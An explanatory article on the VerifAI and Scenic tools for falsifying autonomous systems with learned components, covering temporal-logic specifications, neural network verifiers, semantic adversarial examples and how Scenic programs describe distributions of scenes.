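# VerifAI and Scenic: Berkeley's simulation tools for finding failures in systems with learned components

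## From verifying hardware to systems that contain neural networks

VerifAI and Scenic are open-source tools for finding failures in machines that depend on neural networks, such as self-driving cars and aircraft that steer themselves on the ground. Sanjit Seshia's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and its collaborators published them in 2018 and 2019. Scenic is a programming language in which an engineer describes the situations a machine may encounter and how likely each variation is. VerifAI picks situations from this description, runs them in a simulator and looks for runs that violate a requirement the engineer has written as a formula.

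The tools grew out of formal verification, the part of computer science that uses mathematics to show that a design does what it should. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verification problem by three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property φ that the system should have. *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) writes the question as "Does S || E satisfy φ?", where the two bars mean that the system and environment run together. When the answer is no, tools usually provide a counterexample, which is a concrete run that violates φ. Some also provide a proof when the answer is yes.

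In the same talk, Seshia uses the example of a car approaching a broken-down vehicle with traffic cones behind it. The car keeps its lane until a neural network estimates from the camera image that the cones are less than 15 metres away, then changes lane. S is the car, including the network, the steering controller and the car's physics. E is the road, the cones and the broken-down vehicle. Together they form a closed loop, because steering changes what the camera sees, which changes the network's estimate, which in turn changes the steering. One run of the loop produces a trace, the record over time of positions, speeds and whatever else matters for φ.

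Since φ concerns whole traces, engineers write it in temporal logic, a notation that Amir Pnueli introduced in the late 1970s for reasoning about how systems behave over time. Its two main operators are "always" and "eventually", and each can carry a time window. Seshia's driving formula is G[0,τ](dist(vehicle, obstacle) > δ), where G means "always". It requires the distance to the obstacle to exceed δ at every moment from the start until time τ. If the car gets too close for even a tenth of a second, the trace violates the formula. But a car that stops short of the cones and never moves again satisfies it. To rule that out, an engineer could add an "eventually" formula requiring the car to be past the cones at some moment in, say, the first thirty seconds.

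Falsification is a directed search for a trace that violates φ. It runs the closed loop repeatedly in simulation, using the results of each run to choose the next. Any violating trace it finds is a counterexample, which shows that the system does not satisfy φ. The system may still violate φ even if the search finds nothing.

### Proof for chips and programs

For hardware and some kinds of software, engineers can often prove that a system meets its specification. In a cache coherence protocol, for example, several processor cores keep their own copies of the same memory cell, and two cores must never have permission to write to it at once. A model checker starts from the protocol's initial states and computes every state reachable in one step, then in two, and so on until no new states appear. If it finds a forbidden state, the path to that state is a counterexample. Otherwise, the property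 holds for every possible run. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts, so practical tools represent huge sets of states with compact logical formulas instead of listing them one by one.

Solvers check those formulas. A SAT solver determines whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, extends this to formulas about integers, arrays and functions. To prove a claim, the tool negates it and uses the solver to search for values that make the negation true. If none exist, the claim always holds.

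*The UCLID Decision Procedure* (Lahiri and Seshia, 2004) gives a small example. A program step writes the number a into every memory cell whose content is below a + 1. The claim is that, for any function f, if f gives the same result for the contents of cells a and b, the step leaves cell b unchanged. Their tool, UCLID, refuted this with a counterexample in which a is 23, b is 32, cell 23 contains 18, cell 32 contains 22, and f maps both 18 and 22 to 3. The condition holds, but the step overwrites cell 32 with 23 because 22 is below 24. UCLID found this counterexample by substituting the definition of the memory update, replacing each use of f with a plain symbol, and encoding the resulting formula in true/false variables for a SAT solver. Although there are infinitely many integers, a finite set of values is enough to settle any claim in the restricted logic that UCLID handles, so the encoding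 doesn't change the answer.

Seshia's career in verification started with UCLID. Bryant, Lahiri and Seshia (2002) introduced the logic behind it in *Modeling and Verifying Systems Using a Logic of Counter Arithmetic*. They designed the logic for pipelined processors and for systems with infinite memories and queues, which have too many states to check one by one. Seshia completed a PhD under Randal Bryant at Carnegie Mellon University in 2005, with a thesis on translating arithmetic into Boolean logic (Mathematics Genealogy Project, *Sanjit Arunkumar Seshia*), and joined the Berkeley faculty the same year (IIT Bombay, *Prof. Sanjit Arunkumar Seshia*). By then, Lahiri and Seshia were benchmarking UCLID on microprocessor designs, cache coherence protocols and device drivers.

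The group continued to use proof for systems of this kind. Seshia and Subramanyan's *UCLID5* (2018) presented a successor tool and used it to prove by induction an integrity property of a protected memory region in a processor model. Seshia also began working on systems for which proof tools were of little use.

### Engine controllers and Breach

The same methods do not carry over easily to an engine controller, although it is also software, because of the engine it controls. Pressures and speeds vary continuously, while gears and switches jump from one setting to another. For such mixed systems in general, whether even a simple safety property holds is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Some tools prove properties by simplifying the dynamics, but Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013), in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, a collaboration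 between Berkeley, UC Riverside and Toyota, reported that in their experience these tools had not scaled to complex control systems.

A more mundane problem was that nobody had written φ. Requirements in the car industry tended to be phrases like "better fuel-efficiency" or "signal should eventually settle". The journal version, *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2015), adds that companies mostly used formal tools to check how much of the controller's code their tests exercised. Such a check doesn't cover the engine, which is half of the loop.

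Their remedy builds on Breach, a toolbox by Alexandre Donzé, then at Berkeley, for analysing simulations with temporal logic. The engineer supplies a formula with blanks, for example "always, speed stays below __ and engine speed stays below __". Breach fills the blanks with the tightest values that fit all the traces so far. Then a falsifier searches for a trace that violates this requirement. If it finds one, that trace joins the others and the cycle repeats. Otherwise, the procedure stops and the engineer has a candidate specification.

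The 2013 paper added a falsifier to Breach that describes each input signal with a few numbers. For the throttle, these are how far the driver presses the pedal and when. Starting from several random points, the falsifier adjusts the numbers little by little, guided by a score for how close the trace came to violating the formula, and keeps the worst trace it finds. On a textbook model of an automatic transmission, simulation quickly showed that the car could exceed limits of 120 mph and 4,500 rpm. Mining then gave limits that the search could not break, 155 mph and 4,858 rpm. Breach's falsifier and S-TaLiRo, a falsifier from another group, led to the same figures, which is mildly reassuring because the method depends on random starting points.

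The more interesting test was an industrial model of a diesel engine's air system, with more than 4,000 blocks in the modelling language Simulink. The falsifier found violations of seven candidate requirements for the highest pressure in the intake manifold, but none of the eighth, after 7,000 simulations and 13 hours. Next the researchers tried to mine a requirement for how quickly the pressure settles. The procedure kept increasing the candidate settling time almost to the length of the simulation, because it had found a run in which the pressure never settled. The search had exposed a real bug, which the designers confirmed, although nobody had specified a check for oscillation. The team traced the bug to a wrong value in a lookup table.

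One bug in one engine model is an anecdote, but a good one, because the model was industrial and its designers accepted the finding. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a falsifier may miss a counterexample that exists, but argue that a requirement which survives extensive simulation is probably close to the true one. That argument depends on how well the inputs are described, since the search cannot test any pedal movement that the handful of numbers cannot express.

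Proof and search can also help each other. Yamaguchi, Kaga and colleagues (2016), in *Combining Requirement Mining, Software Model Checking and Simulation-Based Verification*, a joint talk by Toyota and Berkeley, started from Toyota's experience of model checking a single software module. The work took 560 minutes, half of it spent figuring out what the counterexamples meant for the rest of the car. One counterexample required an atmospheric pressure of 3.5 bar, which no car on Earth will encounter. The problem is general, because a failure in a component matters only if the rest of the system can bring it about. So the team used Breach to mine the range of values that each input to the module takes in the running system, and gave those ranges to the model checker. They then used Breach again to search for a drive that would lead the whole system to the failure the model checker had found.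 They tried this on an engine controller with 300,000 lines of C code in which they had planted a fault. The combination found the fault over 20 minutes sooner than simulation-based search alone, which is a modest saving on a single fault.

### Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence

A 2016 paper by Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry describes how neural networks made all of this harder. In older applications, S is a circuit or a C program, and the verifier has all of it. A deep network trained on millions of examples is also, in a sense, available in full, but nobody has a compact model of what it does, and further training will change it. It may be impossible even to list the variables that belong in E for a car in rush-hour traffic. φ is also hard to write, because nobody knows how to express in logic what it takes for an image to contain a pedestrian. The paper sorts such difficulties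 into five challenges and offers a principle for each. A revised version appeared in the July 2022 issue of *Communications of the ACM*.

The group uses the word "verification" broadly. Seshia and colleagues define Verified AI as the goal of building systems with mathematical proofs of correctness, but in the same paper they count any technique that uses some aspect of formal methods as formal verification. This includes simulation that uses heuristics to search for violations of a formal specification, which other researchers call "semi-formal". Falsification with Breach and most of what VerifAI does fit this broad meaning.

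Public money paid for much of this work. In September 2016 the US National Science Foundation gave a team that included Seshia and Richard Murray of Caltech $4.6 million over five years for VeHICaL, a project on machines that share control with people (TerraSwarm Research Center, *TerraSwarm PIs Sanjit Seshia and Richard Murray Receive NSF "Frontier" Award*, 2016). *CPS* (Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) presents Scenic and VerifAI among the project's results.

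The other large source was Assured Autonomy, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. In announcing it, DARPA (2017) argued that existing safety standards assume a human operator and a system that stops changing once it is in use. Showing that a self-driving vehicle is as safe as a human driver by counting accidents per mile would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades. DARPA also said that simulation offered "very little confidence" about rare events with grave consequences. The programme nonetheless funded VerifAI, which partly answers this objection because it can steer towards failures, whereas ordinary simulation finds them only by chance. Steering does not show how often a failure would occur on a real road, however, so that part of the objection remains. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists VerifAI among the results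 of the programme's first phase, in which Berkeley worked with Boeing on an aircraft that taxis by itself.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced the toolkit. Tommaso Dreossi, Daniel Fremont and Shromona Ghosh shared first authorship, and their co-authors were Edward Kim, Hadi Ravanbakhsh, Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia. Scenic's *Credits* list Fremont, Dreossi, Ghosh, Xiangyu Yue, Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia as its first developers, and Kim as a contributor to the library for moving traffic. Fremont, who finished a doctorate under Seshia in 2019, is Scenic's main maintainer.

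In the terms of the original question, a Scenic program supplies E, the user's own code together with a model of the vehicle supplies S, and φ is a temporal-logic formula or some other test of a trace. VerifAI chooses one concrete situation and sends it to the simulator, which runs the closed loop and returns a trace. A monitor checks the trace against φ, and the result can guide the next choice. For the car and the cones, Dreossi and colleagues let VerifAI vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the approaching car's cruising speed and reaction time. VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box, so it only needs to send situations in and get traces back. The developers chose this design so that the toolkit would work with the many simulators that companies already use, but it means that VerifAI gets information about the car only from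 the runs it has tried.

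## Why the group tests whole systems instead of proving properties of networks

VerifAI draws its evidence from the simulations it has run, so it can never show that a car has no failures left. A proof could show that. While Seshia's group was building the toolkit, other researchers were already writing network verifiers, which are tools that try to prove a property of a neural network for every input in a given set. The user supplies the network f, a condition P on its input x and a condition Q on its output. The verifier then tries to prove

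∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x))

which means that whenever an input satisfies P, the network's output satisfies Q. A successful proof also covers inputs that nobody thought of testing.

The group knew a lot about proving properties of networks but still chose to search simulations of whole systems. It did so partly on principle and partly for convenience, and some of its reasons hold up better today than others.

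### Five challenges and five principles

The reasons come from the 2016 paper on Verified AI, which the group revised in 2020. In the 2021 talk, Seshia summarized the paper as five challenges, with a core principle for each.

| Challenge | What makes it hard | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list everything a car may meet | Use data and probabilities, and work out which assumptions the system depends on |
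| Specification | Nobody can define "pedestrian" in logic | Specify the whole system first, then its components |
| Representing learned systems | Networks have millions of parameters and inputs | Use simpler abstractions, explanations, and inputs described by their meaning |
| Scalable training, testing and verification | The space to search is enormous | Analyse the system in parts, and let meaning direct the search |
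| Design for correctness | Training guarantees no particular property | Train against a tool that returns counterexamples, and monitor the system while it runs |

Seshia calls the search for assumptions in the first row "introspective" modelling. An algorithm examines the system and computes the conditions its surroundings must satisfy for the system to meet φ. The car can then check those conditions with its sensors as it drives. The 2022 version of the paper has three principles for each challenge, fifteen in all.

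### Writing a formula for "pedestrian"

To prove that a network recognises pedestrians, an engineer needs a condition that picks out, from all possible grids of pixel values, the ones that show a pedestrian. Any formula that did this would itself be a pedestrian detector, and the engineer would have to check whether it was right. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, calls a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" to write when a network imitates human perception. A hand-programmed detector would raise the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the task.

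The requirement for the whole car is easy by comparison. For an automatic emergency brake, the survey uses signal temporal logic (STL), a form of temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously. With d as the minimum safe distance, the formula is

G(moving ⇒ dist(car, object) > d)

The formula requires the car to stay farther than d from every object while the car is moving, so a parked car does not violate it when somebody walks past. The formula does not involve pixels, and a program can check it on any trace because the simulator records where everything is.

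For some networks, however, engineers can write a specification. ACAS Xu is a family of networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid another one. Each takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. An engineer can specify that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not output "clear of conflict". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 ACAS Xu networks among the test problems of an annual contest between network verifiers. Engineers can write these specifications because each input has a meaning on its own, unlike a single pixel in an image.

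The group never denied this, and its 2018 survey lists many properties that people can write for networks. One is monotonicity. For example, if a bank's network approves a loan for one applicant, it should also approve one for an otherwise identical applicant who earns more. Checking this means comparing two runs of the same network, which the competition's original format for specifications could not express. A new version of the format can, and the 2026 contest included a set of monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu. The argument from specification therefore applies to perception, while the range of properties that verifiers can check outside perception has grown.

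For images, the usual property is local robustness. The engineer takes one image x that the network labels correctly and asks whether any small change r could alter the label:

∀r. μ(r) < β ⇒ f(x + r) = f(x)

Here μ measures the size of the change and β is the largest size that the engineer cares about. The engineer doesn't have to define a pedestrian, because a person has already labelled x. But the proof covers only images close to x. A network could pass for every image in a test set and still miss a pedestrian in a raincoat if the set has no similar image.

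Some verification researchers accept the point. *CAMUS*, a 2020 paper by Julien Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, described formal verification of perception as still uncharted, largely because there were no relevant properties to verify. Girard-Satabin is also a co-author of the 2026 competition report. *CAMUS* proposes writing the specification with the help of a simulator. Since the simulator placed the pedestrian, a formula can refer to the pedestrian's position, and the simulator handles the pixels. The Berkeley group's approach is similar, but *CAMUS* aims at a proof.

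### Harmless errors and dangerous ones

Research on the weaknesses of image networks has concentrated on adversarial examples. In the standard kind, someone changes many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network changes its answer. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Seshia, Jha and Dreossi, 2020), the journal version of a 2018 conference paper, argues that such examples are a poor guide to whether a car is safe, because the changes may never arise on a road and nobody knows how the wrong answer would affect the rest of the car.

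Their example is a car with an emergency brake that must stay at least two metres from any obstacle. A camera feeds images to Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier, and the brake depends on its output. They generated road images, varying the distance of the vehicle ahead, its sideways position and the brightness of the picture, and recorded which ones the classifier got wrong. In one misclassified image, the other vehicle was too far away to be a hazard. In another, it was driving slightly on the wrong side of the road, close enough that failing to recognise it could violate the two-metre rule. Counting misclassifications gives both errors equal weight, although only the second could make the braking system fail.

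These are semantic adversarial examples, because they change something in the scene rather than individual pixels. VerifAI found another in the scenario with the traffic cones and the broken-down vehicle. Dreossi and colleagues report that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. An engineer can respond to this failure by, for instance, adding pictures of cones in front of orange cars to the training data, but it is harder to know how to respond to one caused by a pattern of invisible noise.

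Seshia, Jha and Dreossi consider pixel changes worth studying for security, where an attacker may choose the input, but they ask designers to give priority to semantically meaningful changes. They add that making a network robust takes effort and computing power, and a company can save both by ignoring errors that never affect braking.

I expect an engineer who builds network verifiers to object that whether an error is "harmless" depends on everything else in the car. Failing to detect a distant vehicle does no damage at 30 km/h, but it may in a faster car with the same network. A proof about the network remains true when the manufacturer replaces the brakes or the controller, whereas the system-level analysis must be redone. The search also labels an error harmless based only on the situations it has tried.

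### The semantic feature space

Searching for errors of this kind requires a description of scenes in terms of their meaning. The group calls it the semantic feature space. Each point s in it lists the meaningful parameters of one situation, such as the positions of the cars, their colours and the time of day. A renderer R, usually part of the simulator, turns s into the image R(s) that the network receives. Seshia and colleagues use this in the 2018 survey to define semantic robustness:

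∀s, s′. s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

If two scenes are similar, the network's answers should be similar too. Repainting one car changes only one coordinate of the scene vector s but may change thousands of pixels by a large amount, so a local robustness check limited to images within a small distance β of the original would not cover the new image. Also, most patterns of pixel noise don't correspond to any scene.

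The braking experiment varied three parameters, which leaves far less to search than varying the pixels of an image would. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible images therefore has more than four million digits, and nearly all of those images look like static.

The definition doesn't specify what "similar" means, because the survey deliberately keeps the symbol ≈ abstract. The car should respond differently if a pedestrian moves half a metre from the kerb into the road, but not if the pedestrian moves half a metre along the pavement. The survey concludes that much work remains on semantic feature spaces. The search also depends on R. If the renderer draws cones badly, the search may find failures that would not occur with a real camera. If the engineer has no parameter for dirt on the lens, the search will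 never find a failure caused by dirt.

Network verifiers have begun to use a similar idea. One problem set in the 2026 competition joins a generator network, which draws camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, to a second network that evaluates them. The verifier works on the combination, which has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs: the distance and a few numbers that control the rest of the picture. The generator serves as R, and a verifier can analyze it because it is also a network. Any proof covers only the images that the generator can draw, so it still matters whether those images are realistic.

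### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The group also argued that images and networks were too large for exhaustive analysis. Its versions of the braking example used networks with up to 60 million parameters. But a large number of possible inputs does not by itself rule out a proof. UCLID could already decide claims about infinitely many integers, and network verifiers analyze whole sets of inputs at once.

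Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. One neuron outputs max(0, x₁ − x₂), another outputs max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the network adds the two. The requirement is that the sum never exceeds 1.5. From the input ranges, a verifier can compute that each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. That bound is too loose to prove the requirement, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1, so the requirement always holds.

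Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, and a large network may have millions of neurons. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, reduces the need for splitting by bounding each neuron with a straight line instead of a fixed number. In the example, the lines show at once that the sum is at most 1, because they preserve the fact that one neuron's input is the negative of the other's. The tool runs these calculations on graphics processors and splits cases only where the bounds are still too loose.

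Ladner and colleagues describe the test problems in detail, and a selection gives an idea of the range.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small learned controller | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers that classify images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Tiny ImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million |
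| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | 150,000 |

The largest of these has more than twice as many parameters as the networks the group described as too big, and the Collins Aerospace problems have about two thirds as many inputs as a 1000 by 600 colour image. The premise is therefore out of date as a claim about size alone.

The field is also growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 25 problem sets. A year later there were eleven teams and 30 problem sets. Building a verifier has become easier too. With the coding agent Claude Code, two researchers at Stony Brook University took two months to make Vibecheck, which came second in 2026.

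These figures need careful reading because participants vote problem sets into the competition, whether or not any tool can solve them. The VGGNet16 set allows six hours for 18 problems, or twenty minutes per problem. In image classification, a problem typically concerns small changes to one picture. But a thirty-second drive filmed at thirty frames a second contains 900 pictures, and each depends on how the car reacted to the earlier ones. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem". For larger networks, NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, can fall back on a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

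Even a completed proof has limits, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while computers round them. Earlier contests allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that slightly violated the stated constraints. This changed the problem, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The organisers tightened the rule for 2026, but they acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary may still pass or fail depending on numerical details.

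Verifiers also use falsification. NNV first simulates a fixed number of inputs to look for a counterexample, and attempts a proof only if it finds none. When the property is false, a search that takes little compute often finds a counterexample, which makes the proof attempt unnecessary.

### Unknown road users and black-box simulators

People who verify hardware usually handle an uncertain environment by letting it behave in any way within stated limits and proving that φ holds for every such behavior. Every car on the road would be unsafe by this standard, because another driver could always ram it. The group therefore prefers to assign probabilities to what other road users do, so that it can concentrate its analysis on situations that are reasonably likely.

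In the 2021 talk, Seshia ranks three kinds of uncertainty by difficulty. The easiest is uncertainty about parameters, such as the exact position of a parked car. Uncertainty about behaviour is harder, and uncertainty about which agents and objects are present is the hardest. Seshia addresses the easiest kind with probabilistic programs such as Scenic. For unknown objects he proposes introspective modelling, which was still mostly a research direction in 2021.

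Simulation does not remove this difficulty, because a search will never put a mattress on the motorway unless somebody has included mattresses in the environment model. Leaving them out can invalidate a proof that the car is safe, and it equally undermines any confidence an engineer takes from a search that found nothing. It does not invalidate a crash that VerifAI has found in some other situation.

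Dreossi and colleagues treat the simulator as a black box, a choice they present as pragmatic. Proofs about closed loops that contain networks do exist. For example, CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, can analyse a network that controls a car and must keep a safe distance for a given period, but it needs a mathematical model of how the car moves. A commercial driving simulator combines a physics engine, a graphics engine and the software that controls all the other road users, and no verifier has a mathematical model of the whole system.

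A falsifier only needs to run a system, so the system's internals hardly matter. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) applied the falsifier S-TaLiRo to eight control systems, including a cruise control, a wind turbine and a rocket landing. Each system came in two versions, one with a conventional controller and one with a network trained by trial and error. S-TaLiRo can run both versions, but it may not find their faults. Yusuf and Gaaloul warn that verification methods that work for conventional systems often fall short on systems with learned controllers, and that falsification may need to be adapted for them.

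### Testing, proof and "guaranteed safe" AI

Dreossi and colleagues fairly describe network verification as "complementary" to VerifAI, since a verifier can rule out every failure of a narrow kind, while simulation can find failures that involve the whole car. In principle, researchers should also be able to derive what to prove about the network from the system-level requirement. The 2018 survey concedes that the group could derive guidance on where to look for counterexamples, but not a specification for the network. Researchers later applied both simulation and proof to a Boeing aircraft that taxis by camera, which allows a direct comparison of the two methods.

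Seshia has since made a much stronger case for proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper he wrote with sixteen others, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical AI system, because testers may miss serious failures and conditions in use may differ from those in the test. They want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model and specification correspond to E and φ, and the verifier checks S against them.

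The paper grades verifiers from 0 to 10. Level 3 covers tests that fill in a template at random, which resembles sampling scenes from a Scenic program. At level 4, a tool uses the system's responses to choose further tests, as VerifAI's active samplers do. Level 5 adds information about the system's internal state. Strong guarantees begin only at level 8, where the tool can report how much of the space it has not yet covered. Level 9 requires a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof that people can read and check. By this standard, which Seshia endorsed, VerifAI's basic search is useful testing but some way short of a guarantee. The group's later work on probability bounds and component contracts moves towards the higher levels.

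The position paper recommends system-level specifications over component-level ones for the reason the Berkeley group had given, that engineers can define safety for a whole vehicle even when they cannot define correct object detection. It also names Scenic as one way to write the world model for a self-driving car.

That model matters as much for a proof as for a test. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system meets its specification. With an error probability of one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps, which is less than two minutes of driving at ten steps a second.

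## How a Scenic program describes a set of scenes

Nobody can write a world model for a car by listing situations, and choosing them at random does not work either. If a program scatters twelve cars over a map at random, many will face sideways or backwards and some will overlap. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018) designed Scenic to avoid this. It is a probabilistic programming language, in which a program can draw values at random and impose conditions on the outcome. People mostly use such languages to infer the likely causes of data, but each run of a Scenic program generates a scene, which is a concrete arrangement of objects that a simulator can load.

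Scenic first appeared in a Berkeley technical report in April 2018, and the group presented it at PLDI, a programming languages conference, in June 2019. That version described static scenes.

### A badly parked car

The program below places a badly parked car at the side of a road. It adapts one of the 2018 examples, adds a condition from another, and uses the newer notation from the extended *Scenic* paper (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020).

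```
from scenic.simulators.gta.model import *
ego = Car
place = OrientedPoint on visible curb
tilt = Range(-15, 15) deg
parked = Car left of place by Range(0.2, 0.6),
    facing tilt relative to roadDirection,
    with viewAngle 30 deg
require parked can see ego
```

The import line loads a library for one simulator, here the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Scenic itself contains only general geometry, so the library supplies the roads, the kerbs, the direction of traffic at each point and the definition of a car. The researchers had no explicit map of the game's world, so they made one from a bird's-eye image, using edge detection to find the kerbs. The map was imperfect, and they had to remove by hand the images in which a car stood on a pavement or a central reservation.

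`ego = Car` creates the car whose camera takes the picture. Since the line gives no position, Scenic uses the library's default, which places the car at a uniformly random point on any road, facing the direction of traffic.

In the next line, `visible curb` is the part of the kerb within the ego car's view, and `on` picks a uniformly random point on it. An `OrientedPoint` has a direction as well as a position, and this one takes its direction from the traffic beside the kerb.

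`Range(-15, 15)` draws a number uniformly between −15 and 15. Scenic draws it once, so if the program used `tilt` for two parked cars, both would be crooked by the same angle. The engineer writes `resample(tilt)` to get a fresh value for the second car.

The parked car is 20 to 60 centimetres from the kerb. Scenic measures this gap from the side of the car, then adds half the car's width to get the car's position, which is its centre. With a gap of 0.4 metres, the centre of a car 1.8 metres wide is 1.3 metres from the kerb. The `facing` line then turns the car away from the direction of traffic by the angle `tilt`. Without `relative to roadDirection`, Scenic would measure the angle from north, and most of the cars would stand across the road.

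The last line is a hard requirement, which every scene must satisfy. Some part of the ego car must lie within a set distance of the parked car, inside a 30-degree cone in front of it. This means the parked car faces roughly towards the camera. If the camera looks straight ahead, the remaining scenes mostly show cars parked on the far side of a two-way street.

By default, Scenic also requires that every object lie inside the permitted area, that no two objects overlap, and that each object be visible from the ego car. The example can break the first requirement. If the parked car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and sits 0.4 metres from the kerb before it is tilted, a tilt of 15 degrees pushes one corner about 15 centimetres past the kerb. Cars in this library must stay on the road, so Scenic discards the scene.

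### Specifiers

Phrases such as `left of place by 0.4` and `facing tilt` are called specifiers. Fremont and colleagues modelled them on the many ways people give locations in ordinary speech. For example, "three metres left of the taxi" and "one lane left of the taxi" are different places if the taxi is not parallel to its lane. Formally, a specifier is a function that takes some properties of the new object and returns values for others. Some of these values are optional, so another specifier can override them.

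| Specifier | Sets | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| `at` a point | position | nothing |
| `offset by` a vector | position, measured from the ego object | nothing |
| `on` a region | position, and optionally heading | nothing |
| `left of` an oriented point or object | position, and optionally heading | width |
| `left of` a bare point | position | width and heading |
| `facing` an angle | heading | nothing |
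| `facing` a field of directions, such as the traffic | heading | position |

The engineer may write specifiers in any order, and Scenic works out how to evaluate them:

1. It collects the specifiers that set each property. If two of them set the same property and neither is optional, it reports an error. `Car on road, at (3, 4)` fails for this reason, because it gives two positions.
2. It uses an optional value only where no other specifier sets the property, and reports an error if two optional values compete.
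3. It fills in whatever is missing from the defaults of the object's class.
4. It draws a graph of which specifiers depend on which properties, and reports an error if the graph contains a loop.
5. It sorts the graph so that each specifier comes after everything it depends on, and evaluates them in that order.

For the parked car, `left of place` provides the kerb's direction as an optional heading, but `facing` overrides it. The car's position depends on its width, which by default depends on its model. Its heading depends on its position, since traffic runs in different directions on different streets. Scenic therefore samples a model, looks up its width, computes the position and then sets the heading.

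The expression `Car left of (0, 0), facing roadDirection` creates a circular dependency. A bare point has no orientation, so "left" means the car's left, and the car's position therefore depends on its heading. But its heading depends on the direction of traffic at that position. Replacing the bare point with an oriented point removes the circular dependency, because the point's orientation then defines "left".

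In a conventional object-oriented language, the engineer would have to randomly select the car's model first, calculate the position from the model's width, and pass both to the function that creates the car. The alternative would be to write a separate function for every combination of properties someone might want to set. Fremont and colleagues considered implementing Scenic as a library for an existing probabilistic language, but found that specifiers were hard to express that way.

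### Defaults and classes

A class lists the properties of a kind of object and a default for each. The definition of a car begins, slightly simplified, like this:

```
class Car:
    position: Point on road
    heading: roadDirection at self.position
```

Scenic evaluates the defaults again for each new object, so two cars get independent positions, models and colours. It draws each model uniformly from 13 that the game provides, and each colour from real statistics on car colours. An engineer who writes only `Car` accepts all of these defaults. Properties of the whole scene, such as the weather and the time of day, are global parameters, which Scenic passes to the simulator without interpreting them.

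The same constructs can describe anything from one exact arrangement to "a car on the road". An engineer who has one interesting scene, such as one where a network failed, can write it with fixed numbers and add the word `mutate`. Scenic then adds normally distributed noise to each object's position and heading, with default standard deviations of 1 metre and 5 degrees. It adds the noise last, so shifting one car does not move others that the program placed relative to it.

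### What a program means

Without its requirements, a program defines a probability P(s) for each scene s, or a probability density where values are continuous. Let R be the event that all the hard requirements hold. The program then means the conditional distribution

P(s | R) = P(s) / P(R) if s satisfies the requirements, and 0 otherwise.

For example, `x = Range(0, 1)` followed by `require x > 0.5` makes x uniform between 0.5 and 1.

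Conditioning also changes the distributions of quantities that don't appear in the requirement. The parking program initially distributes the ego car uniformly over all roads, but after conditioning it is hardly ever on a one-way street, because cars parked ahead of it there face away from the camera. The tilt, written as `Range(-15, 15)`, is no longer uniform either. The two directions are not equally common, because turning a parked car's nose out into the road often brings the ego car into that car's cone.

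Requirements are most useful for conditions that are hard to build directly. One of the 2018 examples, still used in Scenic's current tutorial, generates rubble fields for a Mars rover that can climb over rocks. The program puts the rover at a fixed point, the goal at a random point on the other side, and a narrow gap, blocked by a large rock, somewhere between two pipes that the rover cannot climb. A single `require` line keeps the direction to the gap within 10 degrees of the direction to the goal, so that the direct route leads over the rock. This is easier than writing a formula for the joint distribution of goal and gap.

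A soft requirement, written `require[p]`, is for conditions that only need to hold some of the time. For example, an engineer might want at least 90% of the images in a training set to contain a car on the right-hand side of the road. Scenic treats a soft requirement as a hard one with probability p and otherwise ignores it. Fremont and colleagues write that this "clearly ensures" the condition holds with probability at least p.

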